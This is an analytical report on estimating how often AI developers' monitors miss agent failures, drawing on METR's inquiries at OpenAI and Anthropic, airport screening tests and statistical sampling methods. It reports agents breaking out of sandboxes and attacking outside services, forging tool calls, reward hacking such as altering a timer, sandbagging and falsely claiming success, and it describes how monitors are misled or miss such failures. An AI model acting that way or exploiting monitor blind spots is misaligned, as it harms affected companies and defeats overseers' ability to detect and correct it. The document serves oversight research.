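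METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says the inquiry would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. That seems right, and the main findings don't depend on any single anecdote. Still, METR had less reason for confidence when the analysis agents reported finding little or nothing, as they did about attempts to hide from humans, than when they produced an example that a person could check. OpenAI's researchers told METR that they were running their own monitors for severe deception over the transcripts and had found nothing notable so far, which adds only a little reassurance because that work was unfinished.

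METR accepted free computing credits from OpenAI but no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it knew that treating OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four Anthropic incidents. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The additional transcripts are valuable because Anthropic found its earliest incident only after widening its own search. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

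METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers had good access and could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A report on the incidents under similar terms might tell readers what METR concluded about missed failures without including enough evidence for them to check those conclusions.

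### How long discovery took

The table lists discoveries from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, from the fastest to the slowest.

| What somebody discovered | When it happened | Approximate delay | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI | During the evaluation run | Under an hour | PyPI's automatic defences |
| The attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | Under three days | Hugging Face's security team |
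| OpenAI's responsibility for that attack | From 11 July | Nine days | OpenAI's incident responders |
| Forged tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts | From 9 July | Five weeks | METR, on its third visit |
| The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Three months | Anthropic, in its first search |
| The early Opus 4.6 incident | January | Seven months | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR |

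The fastest discoveries came from organisations defending their own systems. The developers, which held the transcripts, took longer.

Outside events prompted both of Anthropic's discoveries. It began the first search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it noticed the missing transcripts because it was preparing to hand records to METR. If OpenAI had disclosed its incident in October, Anthropic's April incident might well have gone unnoticed for six months instead of three. Anthropic needed about a day to find the incident once it looked, so the delay reflects how long it took for someone to look and is weak evidence of how hard the incident was to find.

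These delays probably also understate the typical delay, because the table can include only failures that somebody has found, and recent failures are included only if someone found them quickly. If every failure took six months to discover, a list drawn up in August would include those from January and February but none from April or later.

A company could shorten these delays by searching on a schedule instead of only after an incident. If it searched all its new transcripts once a month, a failure the search could detect would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, and never much more than a month. Failures the search missed would go unnoticed for as long as before, so the company would also need to change its search questions from time to time and read some transcripts that its filter had rejected.

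## Measuring the miss rate with planted and replayed cases

Searching an archive can turn up failures but can't show how many it missed. To measure the miss rate directly, a company needs failures it already knows about. It can plant them among its ordinary runs and count how many lead to alerts. If it plants 50 and 45 lead to alerts, the miss rate for failures of that kind is about 10%. But planted failures may not resemble the ones agents really produce.

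### False threats in airport baggage

Airports test their baggage screeners in two ways. In **threat image projection**, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. In a covert test, a tester tries to carry a real prohibited object or a mock bomb through the checkpoint.

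*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) compares screeners' miss rates on projected images and in covert tests at a European airport, using 1.2 million projected images and 1,184 covert tests from four years. Screeners missed 21% of the objects in covert tests. They missed somewhat over 10% of the projected images in the first two and a half years and apparently 10% or less after that. An airport that relied on projected images alone could therefore have underestimated its miss rate by about half.

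Projected images may be easier to spot because many look wrong. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. The airport also replaced as little as 10% of its images each year, so screeners may have learned to recognise some of them. Their scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images.

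Even so, screeners who did better on projected images also did better in covert tests. Their odds of a catch rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in their projected-image score. A planted test can therefore identify weaker reviewers even if it overstates how well everyone performs.

The result of a covert test depends heavily on how hard the testers make it. The researchers' statistical model implies that an average screener at one of the airport's checkpoints would catch about 82% of guns in bags at the lowest difficulty, 61% at the middle level and 35% at the highest. An airport with these screeners would report a detection rate of 59% if it used all three levels equally and 82% if it used only the easiest.

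Published results from the United States are much worse. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers failed 67 of 70 covert tests, a miss rate of 96%. In one test, an undercover agent set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cited a source who put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%.

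These testers knew the screening procedures and tried to beat them, so 96% is a poor estimate of how often officers miss an ordinary passenger's forgotten knife. The figures also come from people who spoke to the press. Roth (2015), then the inspector general responsible for the tests, told Congress that the official results were secret.

The TSA's own tests may have had the opposite problem. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a programme of roughly 6,500 covert tests a year, mostly of intermediate difficulty, that used local role players. According to GAO, an independent contractor's tests suggested that the TSA's data had overstated how well officers performed. Perhaps some officers recognised the role players, or the airports chose easy tests. An AI developer that plants failures in its own logs could make similar mistakes, so it would be better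 for an outsider to choose at least some of the cases.

Making tests harder can also obscure whether detection is improving. *Covert Testing*, an archived TSA page, explains that testers devise harder tests when officers begin to find the hidden objects consistently. This is good for training, but the detection rate could stay the same while officers become much better. To track changes over time, a company would need to keep some planted cases at a constant difficulty.

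### How many planted cases are enough

When 45 of 50 planted cases lead to alerts, the best estimate of the detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If the true rate were 78%, a result as good as 45 out of 50 would happen only about one time in 40. If it were 97%, a result as bad as 45 would be about as unlikely. Planting more cases narrows the interval, but slowly:

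| Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

A company may only need to show that its detection rate is above some minimum. If it catches every planted case, it needs 59 cases to claim a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. A system that detected exactly 95% of failures would catch 59 in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%, and 58 in a row with probability just over 5%. If the company misses one case, it needs 93 in total to make the same claim. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

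These calculations assume that each case is an independent test. But a company might write five scenarios and make ten versions of each, and a monitor that misses one version will often miss the others for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 cases provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The interval around 90% would then be close to the one in the top row of the table, and the company could conclude little more than that its system probably catches over half of such failures.

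The interval also reflects only sampling error. If every planted case is unrealistically easy to catch, planting more of them will narrow the interval, but the estimated miss rate will still be too low.

### Invented and elicited failures

The easiest way to get a known failure is to have a language model write a transcript of one. The writer controls what goes wrong and where, so the correct answer is clear, and rare kinds of failure are as easy to produce as common ones. But a detection rate measured this way is for invented failures, and the rate for real ones may differ.

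People can check whether the transcripts are realistic. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a collection covering reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Three software engineers who use coding agents every day reviewed the generated transcripts and accepted about 81%.

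This kind of check should remove the worst examples, but it can also make a test easier. The engineers rejected more transcripts on subjective topics, such as code that manipulates the program's running environment. If those transcripts were hard to judge because the misconduct was subtle, the remaining set would have too many obvious cases.

Another method is to put a real model in a situation where it misbehaves, so that the transcript contains a model's actual reasoning and tool calls. The simplest way to do this is to ask the model to misbehave. METR's MALT dataset (2025) has 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. In 1,505 of these, METR had prompted the model to do things such as sabotage the task or deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

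Models often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task. A monitor could catch these runs by spotting such remarks, without understanding what the agent did. METR therefore had another model reword them, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR checked a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits. It still warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real agents may be more subtle.

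Giveaways can be very common. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) searched 3,632 transcripts for remarks about having been assigned an adversarial role, such as being on a "red team", and flagged 34% of the transcripts. The same search flagged only 0.08% of a comparison set in which the agents had not cheated. The search tended to flag too much, so the true share may be lower than 34%.

If a third of planted cases contain such a remark, the measured detection rate can be much too high. Suppose a monitor catches all the cases with a remark and 60% of the others. It would catch about 73% of the planted cases but only 60% of real failures, in which nobody has assigned the agent a role.

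Developers can also build a simulated environment that tempts the agent to misbehave, without instructing it to. Anthropic set ordinary coding tasks that an agent couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, while the much newer Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never did. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

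The best-behaved models produce hardly any failures to test a monitor on, so a developer has to use older or specially trained models. A monitor that catches their failures may be worse at catching a new model's rare ones. A new model could also fail in a way that can't come up in the simulated environment.

Simulations are also hard to score when an agent excuses its actions by writing that nothing around it is real and the monitor accepts the excuse. The claim is true in a simulation, and Anthropic acknowledges that its simulated people can reveal this because their messages read as if a language model had written them. The monitor may therefore have correctly recognised the simulation, or it may have accepted a claim that it would also accept about the real internet. Developers could avoid some of this ambiguity by instructing the monitor to flag any attempt to leave the sandbox, whether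 or not the target appears to be real.

### Failures that happened naturally

Naturally occurring failures contain neither giveaways nor invented behaviour, but they are scarce. METR found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking in MALT and 81 of other behaviour, such as giving up early. It found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most serious.

METR used the collection to test simple monitors, each a language model instructed to rate how suspicious parts of a transcript were. It set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless runs, about as many as its staff could review during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, most of which was prompted. If the reward hacking test included all 103 natural examples, sampling error alone gives the 87% figure an interval of roughly 79% to 93%.

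A 5% false positive rate is practical for METR's evaluations but not for a large developer, which would get about 500,000 false flags in the earlier example of ten million runs. METR says there is considerable room for improvement where reviewers can accept only a few false alarms.

The 87% is probably also too high for natural failures in general, because METR first had to find the examples. It looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and used models to classify some transcripts. Failures that produced ordinary scores and contained no suspicious words were less likely to enter the collection, and a monitor would probably find them harder to detect too. For example, if obvious and subtle failures are equally common, and a search finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, nine tenths of the collection will be obvious. A monitor that catches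 95% of obvious failures and 40% of subtle ones would then score about 90% on the collection but catch only about 68% of all failures.

Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster instead altered the clock so that the scoring software would record a thousandth of the real time, and it described the trick in a code comment. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

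Labels for harmless runs can also be wrong. People reviewed 1,014 of MALT's harmless runs but not the other 8,229. METR presumes those are harmless, but expects about 6% of their labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor tested on the unreviewed runs would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of about 6%. METR used only reviewed runs in its tests.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a monitor's results on one collection of examples are a poor guide to its results on another. It combined reward hacking examples from eleven public collections and tested six language models as monitors on six of those collections. The best models classified about 93% of the examples correctly. But the four strongest models with complete results had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, the two collections of agents using tools over many steps,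 than on the other four collections.

The two groups also differed in subject, length and labelling, so the researchers do not attribute the whole gap to tool use. Still, MALT and TRACE are the collections most like the logs that developers need to monitor. An average taken mostly from short exchanges would greatly overstate how well a monitor works on agents.

Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts over 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of the 572 MALT examples. Their results therefore don't cover transcripts as long as many of those from Hugging Face, which ran to millions of tokens. At most 43 examples showed a model interfering with the systems that run its test, the category closest to a containment failure. The four strongest models classified between 54% and 72% of these correctly.

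Quan and colleagues also showed why developers should test a monitor on cases from a source they did not use to build it. They trained a small model to detect reward hacking and measured how often it rated a bad response as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 99.7% on new examples from the sources it had trained on. When they held each source out of training in turn, the model averaged about 90% on the held-out sources, and on one of them training lowered its score from 87% to 73%.

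For the same reason, a test set loses value once it is public, because new models may train on it. METR released 7,179 of MALT's transcripts and kept the other 3,740 private.

### What replaying an incident can measure

A replay runs the transcript of a real incident through a monitor, so both the failure and the rest of the transcript are realistic. Replays also help show why a monitor fails, because researchers can change one thing and run the transcript again. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, its offline monitor flagged far more actions.

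But replays give a poor estimate of the average detection rate, because there are very few incidents to replay and all of them were eventually found. The monitors were also often built or expanded after the incident, when their developers knew what to look for, as with Anthropic's new live monitor and OpenAI's expanded chain-of-thought monitoring.

Hindsight can greatly inflate a monitor's measured catch rate even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a monitor's instructions on three old incidents, and each version has an independent 30% chance of catching all three. The chance that at least one version catches all three is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The developer would keep that version and could truthfully report that it catches every known incident, although it might have only a 30% chance of catching all of the next three.

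A developer can avoid this problem by finalizing the monitor before testing it on an incident that played no part in its design. Anthropic's fourth incident could be used to test any monitor that the company's staff finished without drawing on that incident, since the company's replays covered only the first three. One case would provide little information about the detection rate, but it would be a fairer test than the other three, and a developer could repeat the test with every new incident.

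A replay also doesn't show how the agent and the staff would respond, because the transcript continues as if nothing had been blocked. Restarting the agent after a block, as Anthropic did, shows what it might have done next, but doesn't test whether a reviewer would notice the flags among a week's other work.

Researchers can combine the realism of a replay with the larger numbers of a planted test by inserting failures into ordinary transcripts. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes a pilot test of Anthropic's auto mode in which Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. Anthropic then adopted Apollo's recommendations. This method requires the monitor to find each failure among normal work, though the point where the failure was inserted may be noticeable. Researchers also test monitors adversarially by searching for harmful behaviour that a monitor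 fails to flag, which gives something closer to a worst-case miss rate than an average one.

### Testing the whole chain

All of these tests measure monitors. A company that wants to know how many failures lead to action has to plant cases in its ordinary process, without telling the people who review the alerts. A monitor's detection rate can differ widely from the company's overall catch rate. In the first section's invented example, the monitor flagged 80% of the failures it read, but the company caught only 12% of all failures.

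If the company planted 50 cases in that system and recorded how far each one got, the results might look like this:

| Stage | Cases that passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 49 of 50 | 98% | 89% to nearly 100% |
| Read by a monitor | 12 of 49 | 24% | 13% to 39% |
| Flagged | 10 of 12 | 83% | 52% to 98% |
| Recognised by a person | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Acted on | 6 of 7 | 86% | 42% to nearly 100% |
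| Whole chain | 6 of 50 | 12% | 5% to 24% |

The company would learn that it catches at most about a quarter of such failures and that most misses happen because nobody reads the records. It would learn very little about its reviewers, who saw only ten of the cases. To test the reviewers properly, it could send more planted cases directly to the alert queue, as long as it didn't count those in the rate for the whole chain.

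Where the company plants a case determines which stages of monitoring it tests. A false transcript placed in the archive tests reading and every later stage, but not recording. Testing recording requires an agent or staff member to do something real but harmless that the logs should capture, such as connecting from a sandbox to an outside server that the company owns. Similarly, at airports, a projected image tests only the person at the X-ray screen, while a covert test also covers alarms, bag searches and pat-downs.

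Planted cases can reveal broken connections that testing the monitor alone would miss. For example, a setting turned off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers for its feedback contractors. A test of the classifiers would have shown nothing wrong, but a single conversation planted in the contractors' traffic that produced no alert would have been a reason to investigate. Somebody would have had to think of planting one there, though, and according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), Anthropic had not included this traffic in the scope of its February risk report. It would help to choose where to test from a full list of systems that run models, rather than a list of those the company believes it monitors.

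Reviewers must be unable to tell which cases are planted. A special account name, an odd timestamp or a scenario they have seen before could give one away. They should find out only after they have closed or escalated the case. Airport screeners learn at once whether a suspected threat was projected. Buser and colleagues note that if it was not, screeners may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

A reviewer who recognises a failure may assume it is a test. Suppose staff read 50 runs a week and 3% are planted failures, similar to the 2.9% rate at the European airport. They would see about 78 planted failures a year. If they also saw one real failure, a reviewer who dismissed every failure as a test would be right 78 times out of 79. Staff therefore need to treat each case as real until someone running the test tells them to stop. That person should preferably do so just before staff shut down important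 work or contact another company.

At that rate, planting 59 cases would take about nine months. Measuring individual reviewers would take far longer. The airport needed about 100 projected images per screener to compare screeners with even modest reliability, and a whole log-review team would take more than a year to see that many planted cases. Planting cases more often would speed this up, but reviewers would then see failures more often and would probably catch a larger share of them than they would without the test.

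The company should also plant some harmless cases, especially ones that look suspicious. Otherwise reviewers who escalate everything would get a perfect score. The airport's system could not measure false alarms, partly because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. Systems that show complete images of stored bags can include bags with no threat in them.

Two exercises at Anthropic resembled parts of such a test. Bowman had to find the saboteurs among five models, but he knew he was being tested. The METR researcher who posed as a misbehaving model worked much like an undercover tester at an airport, but one person's attempts can't provide a detection rate.

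OpenAI could run a full test of its new 30-minute targets for alerting staff and pausing suspicious activity by planting a failure early on a Sunday morning. If it met both targets in 18 of 20 such drills, its observed success rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

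## Estimating the misses in ordinary traffic

Planted cases measure how well a company catches the kinds of failure it thought to plant. To estimate how many real failures it missed, the company has to examine its ordinary traffic, where nobody knows in advance which cases are failures. Doctors, lawyers and biologists have long had similar problems, and most of the available methods come from their fields.

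### Why checking only the flags hides the misses

A doctor may order biopsies only for patients whose scans look suspicious. The biopsies show how many of these patients have cancer, but not how many of the others do. The scan's detection rate calculated from the biopsies alone would be 100%, because every patient with confirmed cancer had a suspicious scan. Begg and Greenes described this problem, called **verification bias**, in 1983.

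Most monitoring of AI agents can't show how many failures the monitor missed, because staff read only the runs it flags. In the first section's example of 10,000 runs, staff would read the 116 flagged runs and find 16 failures. The monitor missed four others, but the staff's results would look the same if it had missed 400.

In Anthropic's review of its feedback contractors' chats, Claude Sonnet 5 checked about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a reasonable check of the flagged transcripts, but The Next Web mentions no sample of the unflagged chats. Without one, nobody can estimate how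 many harmful chats the model missed.

Begg and Greenes's correction requires staff to check some unflagged cases too. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, it uses the share of checked cases that turn out to have the disease, separately for positive and negative test results. Suppose a monitor flags F runs and leaves U unflagged. If a share x of the checked flagged runs and a share y of the checked unflagged runs contain failures, then

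detection rate = Fx / (Fx + Uy)

This removes the bias, but the estimate can still be very imprecise. In the example, the true detection rate is 80%. If staff checked a random 1% of the 9,884 unflagged runs, they would have a 96% chance of finding none of the four misses, and would then estimate a detection rate of 100%. If they found one, it would represent about 100 misses, and their estimate would be 14%.

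The choice of runs to check must also depend only on whether the monitor flagged them. If staff open an unflagged run because a user complained about it, y will probably be too high. If they check only the most alarming flags, x will be too high, and the monitor's precision will look better than it is.

Correcting for how researchers chose the sample can greatly change the estimated detection rate. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for faulty test tasks in agents' transcripts. People then checked a sample that deliberately included many flagged transcripts. In that sample, GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts (70%) where the task left the required answer format unclear. After the correction, the estimated detection rate was 25%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 51%. The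 true rate may be even lower, because the people checking could see the model's verdicts.

### Sampling the unflagged pile

Lawyers use a similar check when they search for documents. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant emails from a collection far too large to read in full. To estimate how many the search missed, lawyers can read a random sample of the documents it left behind, which they call an **elusion test**. In a patent case that the law firm Sidley summarises, the court described the documents to sample from as those that matched no search term plus those that reviewers had judged irrelevant.

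The decision, which FindLaw reproduces, reports one such test, in which a sample of 2,397 documents from a pile of 590,706 contained two relevant ones. At that rate, the whole pile would contain about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800.

The agent runs sampled for misses should also include flagged runs that a reviewer dismissed. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal search specialists, warns that testing only the unreviewed documents can overestimate the detection rate. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags on training environments, and a sample of unflagged cases would not have revealed those mistakes.

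The share of unflagged runs that contain a failure is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is the share of failures that go unflagged. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. People checked 361 posts that the model had not flagged and found six disclosures. The paper calls this a false negative rate of 1.7%, but it is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. Calculating the miss rate also requires the number of disclosures the model caught.

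About 77% of the model's flags were correct, but the sample of 361 posts can't establish the miss rate, which depends on the share of all posts the model flagged. If it flagged 10%, then out of every 1,000 posts it caught about 77 disclosures and missed about 15, a miss rate of 16%. If it flagged only 1%, it caught about eight and missed about 16, a miss rate of 68%.

For this reason, elusion tests work better for lawyers than for companies looking for containment failures. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, so the search probably missed between 60 and 810. The search had found about 4,000, so its detection rate was between 83% and 99%. If it had found only four, as Anthropic's search for incidents did, the same sample would put the detection rate between about 0.5% and 6%.

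### What a clean sample can rule out

When failures are rare, a sample of unflagged runs will usually contain none. If a share p of the pile consists of misses, the chance that a random sample of n runs contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the **rule of three**, p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

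Anthropic's 30 clean red-teaming transcripts came from a group of 378. Under the rule, up to about 10% of that group, or 38 transcripts, could still have contained concerning misuse. This matters because, according to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts left about 472 million unflagged. If staff read a random 10,000 of these and found no containment failures, as many as 3 in 10,000 unflagged transcripts could still contain one, or about 140,000 in total. Reading the sample at 50 transcripts a week would take nearly four years.

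To rule out ten or more misses with 95% confidence, staff would have to read about 26% of the pile, or 122 million transcripts. If they read a random fraction f, the chance that it contains none of ten misses is (1 − f)¹⁰, which falls to 0.05 at f ≈ 26%. To rule out even a single miss at the same confidence, they would have to read 95% of the pile. These figures are not Anthropic's own but are calculated from its published totals. Anthropic has not reported sampling its unflagged transcripts.

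Anthropic probably missed far fewer than 140,000 failures. Its filter looked for web addresses and other signs of internet access, and a transcript with no such signs is unlikely to contain an attack on an outside company. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) discusses how to include this kind of prior knowledge. The simplest version treats the knowledge as extra clean cases. Counting it as 90,000 transcripts would lower the limit from about 140,000 misses to 14,000. But nine tenths of the evidence would then be an assumption, which could be badly wrong for failures that don't involve the internet.

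The rule also assumes that readers recognise every failure in the sample. If they catch only a share r of the failures, the limit rises to about 3/(nr). Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts must look clean to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. The number is about 60 if readers catch every flaw, 75 if they catch 80% and 120 if they catch half. If Anthropic's readers caught 70% of failures, a clean sample of 10,000 would be consistent with up to about 200,000 misses.

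Small random samples are still useful for finding common problems. If Anthropic's staff used five of their 50 weekly reviews for random unflagged runs, they would read 260 in a year. Finding no misses among them would rule out misses in more than about 1.2% of unflagged runs. The sample is far too small to test for break-ins, but it might reveal that a monitor had stopped working on some common kind of traffic.

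### Reading more where the scores are high

Staff can find more misses with the same amount of reading if they concentrate on runs that nearly triggered a flag, because a monitor's score is often informative near the threshold. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, for example, 88% of the model's high-confidence flags were correct, compared with 59% of its medium-confidence flags. The posts just below the threshold probably included more disclosures than those far below it.

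Staff then have to correct for having read some kinds of run more than others. If run i had a probability qᵢ of entering the sample, each miss they find counts as 1/qᵢ misses:

estimated misses = sum of 1/qᵢ over all the misses found

Horvitz and Thompson published this method in 1952, and Mohl and colleagues used it to correct their results.

Suppose a million unflagged runs contain 100 misses, with 80 in the 10,000 highest-scoring runs and 20 in the other 990,000. Staff have time to read 2,000 runs.

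| How staff choose the 2,000 runs | Misses they find, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pile | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1,000 from the high scorers, 1,000 from the rest | 8 | Under 0.1% |

With the split sample, each miss found among the high scorers counts as ten, so finding eight gives an estimate of 80. But staff have a 98% chance of finding none of the 20 low-scoring misses, and a sample of 1,000 from that group with no misses would still be consistent with as many as about 3,000 in the whole group. If staff did find one, it would count as 990 and raise the estimate from 80 to 1,070. A single estimate could therefore be far off, even though the method is right on average.

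Low-scoring misses could also include serious failures that mislead the monitor, as Mythos 5's did. It might be better to choose runs for review using a signal other than the one that produced the flags. For example, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was hidden from it, so staff could read more of the runs where hiding the reasoning changes the verdict. They could also read unflagged runs with unexpected connections in the network log.

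Every run still needs some chance of selection, because no weight can correct for a kind of run that staff never read.

### Comparing two independent reviews

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, **capture–recapture**, also works for failures in logs if two reviewers search the same runs separately.

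Suppose one reviewer finds 30 failures, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the failures, then the 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40:

total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

The two reviewers found 36 different failures between them (30 + 24 − 18) out of an estimated total of about 40, so they missed about four. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read the whole archive perfectly or know the total in advance.

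The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose the archive contains 60 failures, but both reviewers miss 20 of them because the agent gives a convincing excuse. One reviewer could still list 30 failures and the other 24, with 18 on both lists, and they would estimate a total of 40. They would think they had missed four when they had missed 24. When the same failures are hard for both reviewers to spot, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low.

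Mohl and colleagues' data show how far capture–recapture can undercount misses when two language models tend to miss the same transcripts. People labelled 298 transcripts without seeing any model's verdict, and found 32 in which the agent could get at the answers to its test. GPT-5.4 flagged 17 of the 32 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 15. Together they flagged 20, including 12 that both flagged. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have flagged only about eight. Capture–recapture would give a total of about 21, with only one missed by both models, but by the human labels they both missed 12.

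The models came from different companies, but they had the same instructions and information, and had probably been trained on much of the same text. Two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed even more closely than the two models did, so running one monitor twice would probably give a worse estimate. Two Claude monitors reading the same persuasive chain of thought are likely to have the same problem.

A second reviewer of a different kind should help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases in which an agent claimed to have completed a task it had failed. Simple classifiers based on word frequency found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human checking. The two kinds of monitor evidently make different mistakes, though the result doesn't prove that their mistakes are independent. A search of network logs would differ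 even more, because it doesn't use the agent's words.

Human reviewers also share blind spots, and they miss a lot. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately checked 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked nine, and eight were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 17, and together they had marked 16. But the second person found only about half of the first person's 15, and one of the eight disagreements was apparently not a real missed defect. False finds that appear on only one list inflate the estimated total, so someone should confirm every find before calculating it.

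The method is unreliable when there are very few failures. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its second found four, including the same three. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean the company had missed nothing. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second search, so the searches were not independent. Even if they had been independent, a reviewer who finds all three known incidents could still have a true miss rate of up to 63%.

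### Correcting a model's verdicts

A language model can read the sample of unflagged runs faster than people can, but its count of failures will include some harmless runs and miss some real ones. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in medical screening.

As before, write d for the judge's detection rate, f for its false positive rate and π for the share of runs that contain a failure. The share of runs it flags, a, consists of true and false flags:

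a = πd + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives

π = (a − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a judge flags 1.5% of runs, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The formula gives a true failure rate of 0.5 / 79, or about 0.63%. That estimate falls to 0.38% if the false positive rate is really 1.2%, and to zero if it is 1.5%. The correction is therefore unreliable when failures are much rarer than false alarms.

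Containment failures are usually rare. In Anthropic's July review, about one run in 23,500, or roughly 0.004%, contained a break-in. A judge that caught every break-in and had a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 0.104% of those runs, compared with 0.1% if it raised only false alarms. To tell these two rates apart, Anthropic would have to measure the judge's false positive rate on more than two million correctly labelled harmless runs.

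If people check every flag, they can remove the false ones and ignore f. They can then estimate the total number of failures by dividing the number they confirm by d. Nine confirmed failures would imply 10 in total if the judge catches 90%, or 30 if it catches 30%. The estimate's accuracy depends on the company's value for d, which has to come from a hand-labelled sample or from planted cases, which may be easier to catch than real ones.

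Recent studies suggest that companies should not assume that a is high. Zhang and colleagues at the software company Lumivate tested the automatic check that decides whether conversations with the ordering agent pass. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which a human analyst confirmed 23 defects. With a = 0, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate.

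The language model behind that check had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But its scoring form had no category for most of these bugs, and the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of the notes caused a failure. A flag rate of zero may therefore mean that the monitor's notes cannot trigger a flag.

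When a weak judge does flag some conversations, the true defect rate can be much higher than the rate it flags. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if their judge caught only about a fifth of defects and flagged 10% of conversations, between 29% and 56% could be defective. They present this as an illustration because they assumed the false positive rate and measured detection by type of defect, not by conversation. Their test conversations also included unusually many difficult cases.

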